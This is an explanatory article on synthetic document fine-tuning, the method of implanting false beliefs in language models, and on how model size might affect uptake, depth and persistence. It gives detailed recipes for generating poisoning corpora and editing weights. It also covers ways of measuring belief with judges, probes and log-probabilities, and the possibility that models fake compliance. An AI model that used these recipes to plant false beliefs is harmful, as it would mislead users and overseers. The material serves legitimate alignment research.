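# How model size affects whether language models keep beliefs implanted by fine-tuning

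## What an implanted belief is, and three senses of keeping it

An implanted belief is a claim that a language model treats as true because researchers trained the model on material asserting it. The claim is usually false. In an example that recurs in the research, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents written as if a set of wrong baking tips were true. The tips included baking cakes at 450°F, when most recipes call for about 350°F, and putting frozen butter in the batter. The researchers wanted the model to recommend 450°F as a matter of course when a user asked about cakes. Their paper, *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, takes its title from this method, which is called synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF.

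The false baking tips are a harmless stand-in for claims that safety researchers want to implant, such as wrong instructions that overwrite a model's knowledge of how to make a poison. Many of these uses involve models more capable than those available for experiments, so it matters whether an implanted belief holds better or worse as models grow. Wang and colleagues say the method would have a problem if larger models believed the inserted claims less.

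### Parameters, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The function's output for a given text depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion, and Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so describing their size takes two numbers, the total parameter count and the count active for each token.

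Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. Developers run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model produces "350°F" because many recipes in the pretraining text contain it, not because anyone entered it as a record in a database. The same parameters also hold baking times, the behaviour of sugar in a hot oven and other related knowledge that fits 350°F much better than 450°F. Later training turns the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions.

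Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text. In SDF, that text consists of the invented documents, and the model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining. It gets no instruction to believe anything. If it later recommends 450°F in conversation, it is using a figure it learned from documents that need not resemble conversations.

Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experimenters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), as Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did in *Believe It or Not*. A model's parameters sit in matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

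W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and a rank of 64, B and A together have about 1 million trainable numbers, compared with 67 million numbers in W. Deleting BA restores the old model exactly. The parameters that produced 350°F are therefore still present while the model recommends 450°F, and the implanted belief is added on top of the old knowledge. Training all the weights does not guarantee that the old knowledge is erased either. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. Many of the techniques in that work left the true information in the weights, so a little more fine-tuning could undo the removal.

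### What "believes" means

Wang and colleagues loosely define belief in a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide ...", and add that it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) likewise count a model as believing a fact if it behaves as if it does. Neither definition implies that the model experiences anything.

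This usage goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts that test for language models. In the cake case, the model believes cakes should be baked at 450°F to the extent that someone told only that it holds this belief could predict the default temperature in the smart-oven code it writes, or the burn precautions in its safety advice for a commercial kitchen.

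Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn the idea into a calculation. They put the same uncertain case to a model in 16 ways, some asking for a probability, some for a decision, some offering a bet. They then suppose that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision the link is

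logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and a and b are constants fitted for each kind of question. An observer infers z from some of the answers and tries to predict the others. If the prediction works, "belief" is a useful description of the model. If the answers scatter with the wording of the question, there is no one belief to speak of. Their cases are matters such as whether a patient has kidney disease, not implanted claims, and they set aside whether predictive success is all there is to believing something.

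The obvious objection is that the model may only be playing a part. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed that we see a chatbot as role-playing a character, which lets us use everyday psychological words about it without ascribing to it human traits that it lacks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a recent version: pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The cake documents, then, might have taught the model a character who bakes at 450°F. Models slip into such parts easily. A model that states that the Earth orbits the Sun will assert the opposite when it plays Aristotle, an example from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*

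Part of this dispute is about the word "really", which no experiment will settle, and *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats it as a matter for philosophical debate. If Marks and colleagues are right, the Assistant is a character even when it gives the correct temperature, so calling its answers role-play does not distinguish the 450°F claim from anything else it asserts. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether the model handles the 450°F claim the way it handles facts it learned in pretraining or the way it handles a claim that a user has told it to pretend is true. Sutradhar and Roger aim for the first and treat the second as the failure to avoid.

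A model that pretends well to hold a belief is hard to tell from one that holds it, because both give the same answers until the pretender has a reason to stop. Sutradhar and Roger hold that behaviour alone cannot prove belief. Researchers respond by making pretence harder to keep up, for instance by telling the model to answer according to what it actually believes. They also train truth probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true. Sturgeon and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence and still call "belief" an operational shorthand, which seems appropriately cautious.

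### Uptake, depth and persistence

When someone says that a model "retains" an implanted belief, the word can refer to any of three properties.

Uptake is how strongly the model shows the belief right after the implanting run. Researchers usually measure it by the belief rate, the share of scored answers that agree with the implanted claim. If they ask the cake model 100 plain questions about oven temperature and 90 answers agree with the implanted 450°F, the belief rate on those questions is 90%.

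Depth is how far the belief behaves like ordinary knowledge. Slocum and colleagues, who introduced the term belief depth, break it into generality (the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it), robustness (the model keeps the claim when it scrutinizes it or when others argue against it) and internal representation (the activations for the claim resemble those for true statements). A model can have high uptake and little depth. For example, it might answer "450°F" when asked about cakes, but then estimate a bakery's equipment costs as though the ovens ran at 350°F, or drop the claim as soon as a user says that every cookbook disagrees.

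Persistence is how much of the belief is left after later training on other data. The cake model could pass every test of depth and still go back to recommending 350°F after a company fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations or real recipes. Conversely, a model that has learned little more than to complete one stock sentence about 450°F may still complete it after months of further training, because nothing in the new data relates to it.

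Robustness and persistence are easy to confuse because both concern whether a belief survives something that pushes against it. For robustness, that is an argument in a conversation, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and doesn't carry over to the next conversation. For persistence, it is later training, which changes the parameters. Wang and colleagues write that they had not thoroughly tested how inserted beliefs "persist" when a deployed model is repeatedly given contradictory information. If that information appears only in the model's input and isn't used for training, such a test would measure robustness, and therefore depth, rather than persistence.

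Whether larger models appear to retain implanted beliefs better or worse can depend on which sense a researcher uses. In an invented example, neither a large nor a small model ever recommends 450°F before the implanting run. Straight after it, the large model does so in 95% of answers and the small one in 60%. After both go through the same further training, the rates fall to 60% and 55%. The large model still has the slightly higher rate, but it has lost much more of the belief. It keeps 63% of the increase from the implanting run, while the small model keeps 92%.

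### Two opposed expectations about size

One argument is that larger models should take up a belief more easily because they learn more from each example. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that, in pretraining, larger models reach any given level of prediction error in fewer training steps, with sample efficiency improving by almost a factor of 100 from the smallest model to a very large one. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that models need steadily fewer passes over the training text to memorise 90% of it as their parameter count rises. Slocum and colleagues similarly suggest that size might help SDF because larger models may generalise better from small amounts of fine-tuning data.

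However, a model may memorise documents without believing them. A large model could learn to reproduce the cake documents perfectly and learn just as efficiently that they are an unusual kind of text with no bearing on its answers elsewhere. Efficient learning is also not evidence that a belief will persist, because a model that learns 450°F from fewer documents may also need fewer real recipes to relearn 350°F.

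Larger models might instead be more likely to reject an implanted belief, because they have more knowledge that contradicts it and may be better at noticing the contradiction. Slocum and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent model would recognise the documents as false during fine-tuning, and then ignore them or pretend to comply. Wang and colleagues say their experiments do not rule out more advanced models recovering their true beliefs afterwards, through introspection, knowledge of the technique or a more robust picture of the world.

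In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a separate argument for recovery under later training. In their account, a model that has undergone alignment training (training towards behaviour its developers want) tends to slide back towards its pretraining behaviour when someone fine-tunes it further, and this tendency, which they call elasticity, grows with model size. They explain this by treating training as data compression. The pretraining corpus is vastly larger than the alignment data, so disturbing the parameters disproportionately affects what the model learned from the alignment data. Within this framework, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) distinguishes resistance, the difficulty of moving a pretrained model in the first place, from rebound, its faster return the further it has moved.

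Elasticity is a claim about trained conduct, such as declining harmful requests, and whether it applies to a single implanted fact is a guess until someone tests it. It might, because an SDF corpus is also tiny next to a pretraining corpus. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens in their main runs, while current models are pretrained on trillions. If elasticity does apply, the models that took in the cake claim most deeply might be the quickest to lose it through rebound.

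The two expectations can both be right, since a large model might take the belief up quickly and lose it quickly. To separate them, an experimenter needs to know which property a test measures. For uptake, the first expectation gains support if larger models of the same family need fewer documents to reach the same belief rate, and the second if they need more, especially if they need more only for claims they have grounds to reject. An experimenter can check this by comparing the cake claim with an invented news event dated after the model's training data ends. The news event has a much higher prior plausibility, meaning that the model found it more likely before fine-tuning. If knowledge drives resistance, the gap in uptake between these two claims should widen with model size. The cake claim may also be less implausible to a very small model, which may not have learned the 350°F figure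 well before fine-tuning.

In a test of depth, a larger model would show signs of recovery if it stated the implanted belief as often as a smaller one on plain questions, but less often when a user argued back or asked for careful reasoning. To test persistence, an experimenter would train models of different sizes to the same belief rate and depth, give them the same further training, and compare how much of the belief remains. A greater loss in the larger models would favour the second expectation, and an equal or smaller loss would count against it.

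A flat result, where uptake barely changes with size, would be the hardest to interpret. Size may make no difference, or faster learning and stronger resistance may cancel out. Every model may also already give the implanted answer nearly every time, leaving the measure no room to show a difference.

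## Implanting the belief

How strongly a model adopts a false claim depends on the documents and the training run as well as on the model. A weak recipe could make models of every size look resistant, and a very strong one could make them all adopt the claim fully, so any comparison of sizes depends on the recipe used. Wang and colleagues developed the basic recipe in April 2025. Slocum and colleagues refined it that October and tested many of its steps by changing them or leaving them out.

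### Writing the documents

Implanting a belief starts with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true. For example, Slocum and colleagues wanted a model to believe the made-up claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Their universe context presents fictional evidence for it, including 2018 research by the discoverer, Dr. Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades, and brain scans that revealed the mechanism.

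The detail makes the claim easier to believe and settles questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square doesn't specify whether a year on Earth would still last as long. Without an agreed answer, the generated documents might contradict each other.

A language model then condenses the universe context into a list of key facts. For each fact, it brainstorms types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It turns each type into several specific ideas and writes several documents from each idea. For the cake claim, one type might be a training manual for hotel kitchens, and one idea for it might be a page on avoiding burns when unloading ovens at 450°F. Finally, the model critiques and rewrites each document. Slocum and colleagues estimate that generating 40,000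 documents of about 500 tokens each costs roughly $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with OpenAI's smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

The branching from facts to types to ideas is meant to make the documents diverse. To test whether diversity matters, Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the low extreme, the corpus consisted only of paraphrases of the universe context. Diversity had little effect on answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved results on tasks that involve the claim indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. A model trained only on paraphrases can therefore learn to answer "450°F" when asked, but it uses the figure less in other tasks.

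This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that a million tokens of paraphrased universe context did about as well as a million tokens of documents. But their test showed the model the true and false universe contexts side by side and had it pick the one more likely to be true. Because that test puts the claim directly in front of the model, it wouldn't reveal a loss of generality.

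The document format also seems to help. Slocum and colleagues found that documents written to look like articles or manuals worked better than the same number of tokens of generated expository text that plainly stated the claim.

### Consistency, realism and authority

Wang and colleagues first reported that the critique-and-rewrite step drastically increased belief, but they issued a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it, and the rewriting had been fixing those contradictions. With the bug fixed, the step increased belief by less. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helped, but a second left belief unchanged or slightly weaker.

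Slocum and colleagues deliberately tested the effect of consistency, which the bug had tested by accident. They began with documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported it only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders. They then had Claude revise the documents to fix one kind of fault at a time. Removing contradictions helped substantially, as did stating the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

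Apparent authority also mattered little. Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented people and institutions in the finished corpus with real, well-known ones or believable fictional ones, or removed every affiliation, and none of these changes made a clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, especially the side-by-side comparison, which uses highly technical universe contexts. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so it is hard to tell whether the loss of technical authority was responsible.

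Before fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to judge the documents, and it rated those for most claims as highly synthetic. After fine-tuning, it still took up many of the claims, and even explicit labels calling the documents false weakened its belief only in the egregious ones. A model can evidently learn from a document that it would recognise as fake if asked. This is somewhat surprising, and it weakens one reason for expecting larger models to resist implanted beliefs, namely that they are better at spotting invented text. A future model might make more use of that ability during training.

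Wang and colleagues also trained one model on news reports of real events that took place after the model's original training data ended, and another on synthetic documents about the same events. The real documents were about twice as long, so the researchers matched the two sets by token count. The models learned the events about as well from the synthetic documents as from the real ones, and sometimes better. The comparison covers only true, recent news, which doesn't conflict with anything the model already knows.

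An experimenter can catch many faults by generating about five documents, reading them, and correcting the universe context before paying for thousands. Other faults show up only in large batches. For example, a language model that writes thousands of documents tends to reuse the same few names and phrases, which makes the documents less diverse than intended. Giving the model randomly chosen names and a list of things to avoid can help.

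### The tag and the web pages

Slocum and colleagues put the string "DOCTAG" at the start of each of the 40,000 synthetic documents and add 40,000 web pages to the training set from C4, a public collection of web text. Both additions are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim when nobody has asked about it.

The tag works through the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

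L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and mₜ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't. Slocum and colleagues set mₜ to 0 for the tag, which is what "masking" it means. The model reads the tag before the rest of the document but gets no training in writing it.

If nearly every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by predicting text about cakes in every context. If the tag always comes first, the model can instead learn to predict such text after the tag. The web pages have no tag and are mostly about other things, so training on them also discourages the model from predicting text about cakes everywhere.

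The model doesn't seem to need the tag to believe the claim, since it still gives the implanted answer to test questions that contain no tag. Slocum and colleagues found that using both the tag and the web pages made the model much less likely to raise the subject unprompted, without strongly affecting how deeply it held the belief. Leaving out the web pages brought back some of the unwanted mentions. Keeping the tag but training the model to predict it weakened the belief, most clearly on the side-by-side test and on questions about the claim's consequences. They also tried masking other text, such as a summary of the document or its first third, and some of these variants weakened the belief too.

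The right choice depends on the purpose of the experiment. Someone studying how a model behaves when it believes it is in a certain situation may want the belief to come up even when no question calls for it, which is a reason to drop the tag, the web pages or both. Another option is to use documents closer to the task. If the test asks for smart-oven code, documents about programming ovens should work better than documents about recipes. But the test is then less informative about how well the belief generalizes, because the task is more similar to the training documents.

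### How much training a belief needs

In their standard run, Slocum and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. They trained on the documents once, in batches of eight. Wang and colleagues used the same rank for open-weight models and set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, to 0.00001.

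Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find how many are needed to implant a belief. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. They tested no amounts in between, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. By 10,000 documents, the models showed high belief in the more plausible claims on open-ended and two-option questions. Scores for the egregious claims and on the side-by-side test kept rising with more documents.

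In those runs, a model that trained on more documents also took more training steps, so the two effects can't be separated. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues fixed the number of steps and reduced the number of distinct documents, so that the model saw each one more often. For the more plausible claims, they could cut the number of distinct documents substantially without weakening belief, but belief in the egregious claims fell. One such claim was that programmers routinely mark code with an "ignore below" comment and that reviewers skip whatever follows. Belief in it on open-ended questions fell from 80% with 40,000 distinct documents to 50% with 2,000, each of which the model saw about 20 times.

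It seems that repeated text is enough to implant a plausible claim, while an implausible claim benefits from new text. This also means that 40,000 documents may be too many to show which model sizes learn a plausible claim faster.

With enough training, even a very small adapter can implant a strong belief. After one pass over the 40,000 documents, a model with an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, did much worse than the rank-64 model, but after ten passes the rank-1 model showed strong belief. Its poor result after one pass was therefore due more to slow learning than to a lack of room to store the claim.

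LoRA isn't necessarily the strongest way to implant a belief. Wang and colleagues compared it with training all the parameters of Llama 3.3 70B on egregious claims, and full training implanted them more strongly with no trade-off. Belief also rose on every test as they increased the number of passes over the training data. LoRA takes less compute, but weak uptake with a small adapter and one pass doesn't show that the model resists the claim.

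Some models can't be fine-tuned on plain documents. OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only on an assistant's replies, so Wang and colleagues presented each document as the reply to the user message "DOCTAG". This implanted beliefs more strongly but did more damage to the model's other abilities. Slocum and colleagues tried invented conversations in which an assistant gives the false answer. Training on only the assistant's turns produced a weaker belief than documents did, but training on both sides of the conversation worked as well as documents. Results from models trained in different ways are not strictly comparable, even when the implanted claim is the same.

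### Plausible and implausible claims

The same fine-tuning method can implant some claims but not others. Wang and colleagues sorted their claims into false events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), false events before it, and egregious falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues added a class of subtle technical falsehoods.

| Class | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
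| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

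A model has no competing version of an event after its training cutoff, so the documents only have to add a belief. The model may even find the false version more likely than the true one before any fine-tuning, because the researchers picked newsworthy true events, which tended to be surprising, and in the false versions the surprising thing often doesn't happen. For example, the Assad regime in Syria fell in December 2024, but in the false version government forces crush the uprising. A high belief rate for claims of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the model learned them from the documents, unless one subtracts the rate before fine-tuning.

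Wang and colleagues found that scores on the side-by-side test dropped with each step towards less plausible claims. The plausibility classes are rough, though. Slocum and colleagues used 24 claims in their main tests, nine egregious and five in each of the other classes. The egregious claims include both the cake claim and the claim that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places. Few people would find these two equally hard to accept, and they may not be equally hard to implant in a model.

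Slocum and colleagues therefore looked for a way to measure plausibility directly, before fine-tuning. In one method, they asked the model to rate each claim from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), but these ratings predicted the success of SDF relatively weakly. In the other, they used two-option questions, with one answer that fits the truth and one that fits the false claim. They recorded the log-probability the model gave to the false option, normalised it against the true option and averaged it over the questions about each claim. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the belief rate after fine-tuning from this average.

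The second method worked well, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, so the curve accounts for about 60% of the variation between claims. A researcher can therefore get a fair idea of how hard a claim will be to implant without generating any documents. The probabilities did better than the ratings, although both come from the same model, so how readily a model would choose a claim is apparently a better guide than how plausible it rates the claim.

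The figure comes from only 24 claims, and the curve predicts the level of belief after training, not the increase. A model that already leaned towards the false answer may therefore score high partly because it started high. The prior is also specific to each model, so researchers comparing sizes would need to measure it for each one.

### Why not just tell the model?

A system prompt, the block of instructions placed before a conversation, can get a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F with far less work than fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one for each claim. They also tried a prompt with 20 example exchanges, eight affirming the false claim and 12 giving true answers on unrelated subjects, and another that contained the universe context. The best of the 20 written prompts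 worked best overall, and the universe context worked worst.

When nobody challenges the claim, a good prompt looks about as effective as fine-tuning. The prompted model used the claim in programming tasks and rough estimates, much as the SDF model did. Wang and colleagues found that pasting the universe context into the prompt matched or beat SDF on the more plausible claims but did much worse on egregious ones.

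The difference between prompting and SDF appears when the model's belief is challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model's belief rate fell substantially, while the SDF model's fell only slightly. Prompted models also often gave up the claim in a four-turn debate with another model. Models explicitly told to pretend that the claim was true also scored well on plain questions but badly when they had to scrutinise their reasoning. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not truly change what the model believes.

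The evidence for that conclusion comes more from the model's behaviour than from its internals, because standard truth probes gave high readings for both prompted and fine-tuned beliefs. A prompt also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, however it is worded, so the belief disappears once the prompt is gone, and later training has nothing in the weights to preserve or remove.

Adding a prompt after SDF doesn't reliably strengthen the implanted belief. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, it slightly strengthened belief in subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, but significantly weakened belief in egregious ones. Perhaps a prompt that emphasizes an absurd claim draws the model's attention to the absurdity, though they did not test this explanation.

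### Editing the weights directly

Another approach is to find where a model stores a fact and overwrite it. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a method that treats one of the model's weight matrices as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking", the activations at the end of the phrase form a vector k, the key. The matrix W turns k into another vector, the value, which helps the model to produce "350F". AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ to the matrix such that

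(W + Δ)k = v\* and ΔK₀ = 0

where v\* is the value that leads to "450F", and the columns of K₀ are keys from text that the edit should leave alone. The second condition confines Δ to the null space of those other keys, meaning that the change has no effect on them. Slocum and colleagues computed this null space from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In principle the model then gives a new answer about cakes and the old answers about everything else.

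Model editing suits facts of the form "subject, old object, new object", such as changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome, but a universe context is a story with many connected parts. Slocum and colleagues split each one into single-sentence claims, had Claude 4 Sonnet put these into the required form, and applied the edits together. The edited models did poorly on nearly every test. An edit often implanted one aspect or consequence of the claim without producing a coherent belief, and the models rarely used the claim in related tasks.

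Slocum and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to conflicting demands on sentence length. One false claim they test is that Kansas voters passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights protections, by 52% to 48%. The sentence "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit cleanly but doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it to the rest of the story. Adding the state, year and topic identifies the amendment but makes the sentence longer. The activations at the end of the grammatical subject carry information about everything earlier in the sentence, so the edit attaches the new value to that whole context. A later question with different wording may then produce different activations and fail to trigger the edit.

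SDF uses far more computation than a handful of edits, which might make the comparison unfair. To check this, Slocum and colleagues generated many different rewrites of each claim and applied them all as edits, but found no consistent gain. The small size of the edits probably doesn't fully explain the result, because a rank-1 LoRA adapter can implant a strong belief. However, such an adapter usually changes matrices throughout the model and learns from thousands of passages instead of solving for one chosen association. These experiments used multi-part stories, so AlphaEdit might still do well on the isolated facts it was designed for.

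## Measuring whether the model holds the belief

Fine-tuning a model on documents about a 450°F oven doesn't guarantee that it will believe them, so researchers have to test for the belief afterwards. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that this takes essentially the same techniques as finding out whether an ordinary pretrained model holds some belief. Researchers have no independent record of what the model came to believe, so a belief rate is only as reliable as the test used to measure it.

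### Asking the model

Slocum and colleagues use three direct tests, all taken from Wang and colleagues. In the Open-Ended Belief test, they ask a question about the implanted claim and let the model answer freely. A second language model, the judge, reads descriptions of the true and false versions of the world, along with the question and answer, and decides which version the answer fits. It can also label the answer ambiguous, in which case the researchers discard the answer.

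Of the three measures, this one is closest to ordinary use, but the result depends on the judge. For example, a model might answer that most home recipes give 350°F while professionals prefer 450°F. A judge could reasonably call that answer false or ambiguous because it mentions both figures. The judge's instructions don't settle such cases well. Under one instruction, the judge must mark as ambiguous any answer with substantial facts from "either" version. "Either" presumably means "both", since the literal reading would include even the clearest answers.

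MCQ Distinguish asks the model to choose between the true answer and the implanted one instead of answering freely. It needs no judge, but it shows the model the 450°F answer, which the model might never have given on its own, and it doesn't let the model answer "neither". Random guessing scores 50%. A tendency to pick the first option can also distort the result unless the tester varies the order.

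Slocum and colleagues got similar results from the two tests, perhaps partly because some of the open-ended questions nearly offer a choice of answers. For example, one asks whether a Kansas constitutional amendment passed or failed.

In Context Comparison, the side-by-side test, the model reads both universe contexts in full, reasons about them and picks the likelier one. A model is less likely to show an implanted belief on this test, because it reads a detailed account of the truth just before it answers. Neither prompted nor fine-tuned models showed high belief in the egregious claims here, even though fine-tuned models often gave the false answer to open-ended questions about them.

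Open-ended and two-option questions mostly measure uptake, whereas Context Comparison also measures some robustness and so gives some evidence of depth. A low score on Context Comparison is hard to interpret because the model may never have adopted the claim, or may have adopted it and then abandoned it when it read the alternative. A high score can also arise because the false story reads as more likely, so the tester should give the same pair of texts to the model before fine-tuning.

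Some researchers combine the tests. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages three direct measures into a single False Fact Alignment score. This is convenient for comparing many training runs, but it can hide what matters here. Suppose that one model scores 95%, 90% and 10% on the open-ended, two-option and side-by-side tests, and another scores 65% on all three. Both average 65%, but the first has high uptake and gives way when it sees the truth, while the second has moderate uptake that holds up. (These figures are invented.)

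### Reading the probabilities

Counting answers loses information about how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. If a model always gives its most probable answer, it will say 450°F whether it prefers that answer narrowly or overwhelmingly. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measure the preference itself. They continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 models on text containing false statements, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, and computed the log-likelihood difference for each question:

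ΔLL = LL(correct) − LL(incorrect)

Each LL is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives that answer's tokens. The difference is positive when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and negative when it gives the true answer a lower probability.

In an invented example, a model splits each temperature into two tokens, the number and "°F". After fine-tuning, it gives "350" a probability of 0.02 and "450" 0.60. It gives "°F" a probability of 0.90 after either number.

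LL(correct) = ln 0.02 + ln 0.90 = −4.02

LL(incorrect) = ln 0.60 + ln 0.90 = −0.62

ΔLL = −4.02 − (−0.62) = −3.40

The model assigns the false answer about 30 times the probability of the true one, since e^3.40 is about 30. If it assigned "350" a probability of 0.80 and "450" a probability of 0.01 before fine-tuning, the log-probability difference was +4.38, and training lowered it by 7.78.

The measure tends to favor shorter answers regardless of belief, because every extra token makes the sum more negative. This affects pairs of unequal length, such as "Migraine" and "Cluster headache" in Churina and colleagues' work. Comparing the same pair before and after training removes much of this bias. The measure also covers only two particular wordings. A model might assign "450°F" a higher probability than "350°F" while giving nearly all its probability to some other reply, such as "it depends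 on the cake".

Log-odds put a single probability on a similar scale. If p is the probability that a model gives to the implanted claim, its log-odds are

ln(p/(1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has 2.20 and 0.99 has 4.60. In the cake example, if the two temperatures are the only answers allowed, the implanted answer has a probability of 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97. Its log-odds are 3.40, which is ΔLL with the sign reversed.

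Log-odds are useful near the ends of the scale, where they can show a belief getting much stronger even though its probability barely changes. In another invented example, training raises one belief from 0.50 to 0.60 and another from 0.98 to 0.99. The first gains ten percentage points and the second only one, but in log-odds the first gains 0.41 and the second 0.70. However, log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so a researcher who calculates them from a belief rate of exactly 100% has to make some adjustment, and the result depends on the adjustment chosen.

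Churina and colleagues also tracked the preference through the layers of the model with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into scores for possible next tokens. On a question about a striped animal related to the horse, a heavily trained model still favoured "zebra" in the early layers and switched to the false answer, "okapi", around layer 9. On a question about the fastest animal, the preference for "cheetah" over "tiger" weakened gradually and collapsed only in the last few layers.

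This method compares only the first token of each answer, so it may be unable to distinguish some pairs. One pair in the dataset is 1963 and 1965, for the year of President Kennedy's assassination. If a model reads numbers one digit at a time, the first token of both answers is "1", and the difference is zero at every layer whatever the model believes.

### The wording of the question

Churina and colleagues asked the hockey question in ten formats to check that a changed answer wasn't an accident of phrasing. Answers in several rigid formats, including fill-in-the-blank and a negated true-or-false question, changed when only 10% of the training examples were false. The answer to the plain question changed only when all of them were. A researcher who used just one format could have concluded that the fact was either easy or very hard to change.

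Some of this variation probably comes from the scoring. Before any false training, the model answered "no" when asked whether hockey players hit a puck, and it answered the multiple-choice question with "hockey stick", which wasn't one of the options. In the fill-in-the-blank format, the first answer scored as changed described a puck without using the word, as a small, hard disc of vulcanised rubber that slides across the ice. A format that a model handles badly from the start can't show much about a change in belief, and a different answer isn't by itself evidence that the model believes the implanted claim.

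### Truth probes

Probes look for belief in the model's activations instead of its answers. Slocum and colleagues built theirs from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real things into 14 categories, such as companies, artists and plants. They made 200 true and false statements by pairing descriptions with right or wrong categories. They then ran the statements through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the activations at the last token in layer 35. If h is the list of numbers recorded for one statement, the probe gives

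p(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that true statements get values near 1 and false ones get values near 0. The log-odds of this probability are simply w·h + b, so a probe can also give a graded reading. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes in this way, to follow a model's credence (its degree of belief) in a proposition.

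For each two-option question, Slocum and colleagues gave the probe one statement with the true answer and one with the implanted answer. They counted the belief as present only if the probe classified the statement with the implanted answer as true and the other as false. A probe that classified every statement as true would score zero, and one that classified each statement at random would score about 25%. High scores suggest that the model has replaced the old fact as well as learning the new one.

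The standard probe is a poor test on its own because its readings are high for most prompted beliefs as well as most SDF ones. The probe may partly detect whether a statement fits the conversation so far, which would explain why a prompt can change its readings. When the researchers added a system prompt warning the model that its training had included something false, the readings fell further for prompted beliefs than for SDF ones.

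Probes can also fail on new kinds of text. When statements were written as chat exchanges, the probe's readings for implanted claims were more moderate, but they were also high for the original model, which had never seen the false documents. Part of the apparent belief might therefore come from the probe's errors on this format.

### Adversarial probes

A standard probe is trained only on statements unrelated to the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter, adversarial probes on the implanted falsehoods, labelled as false. These probes test whether any direction in the activations separates the implanted falsehoods from true statements.

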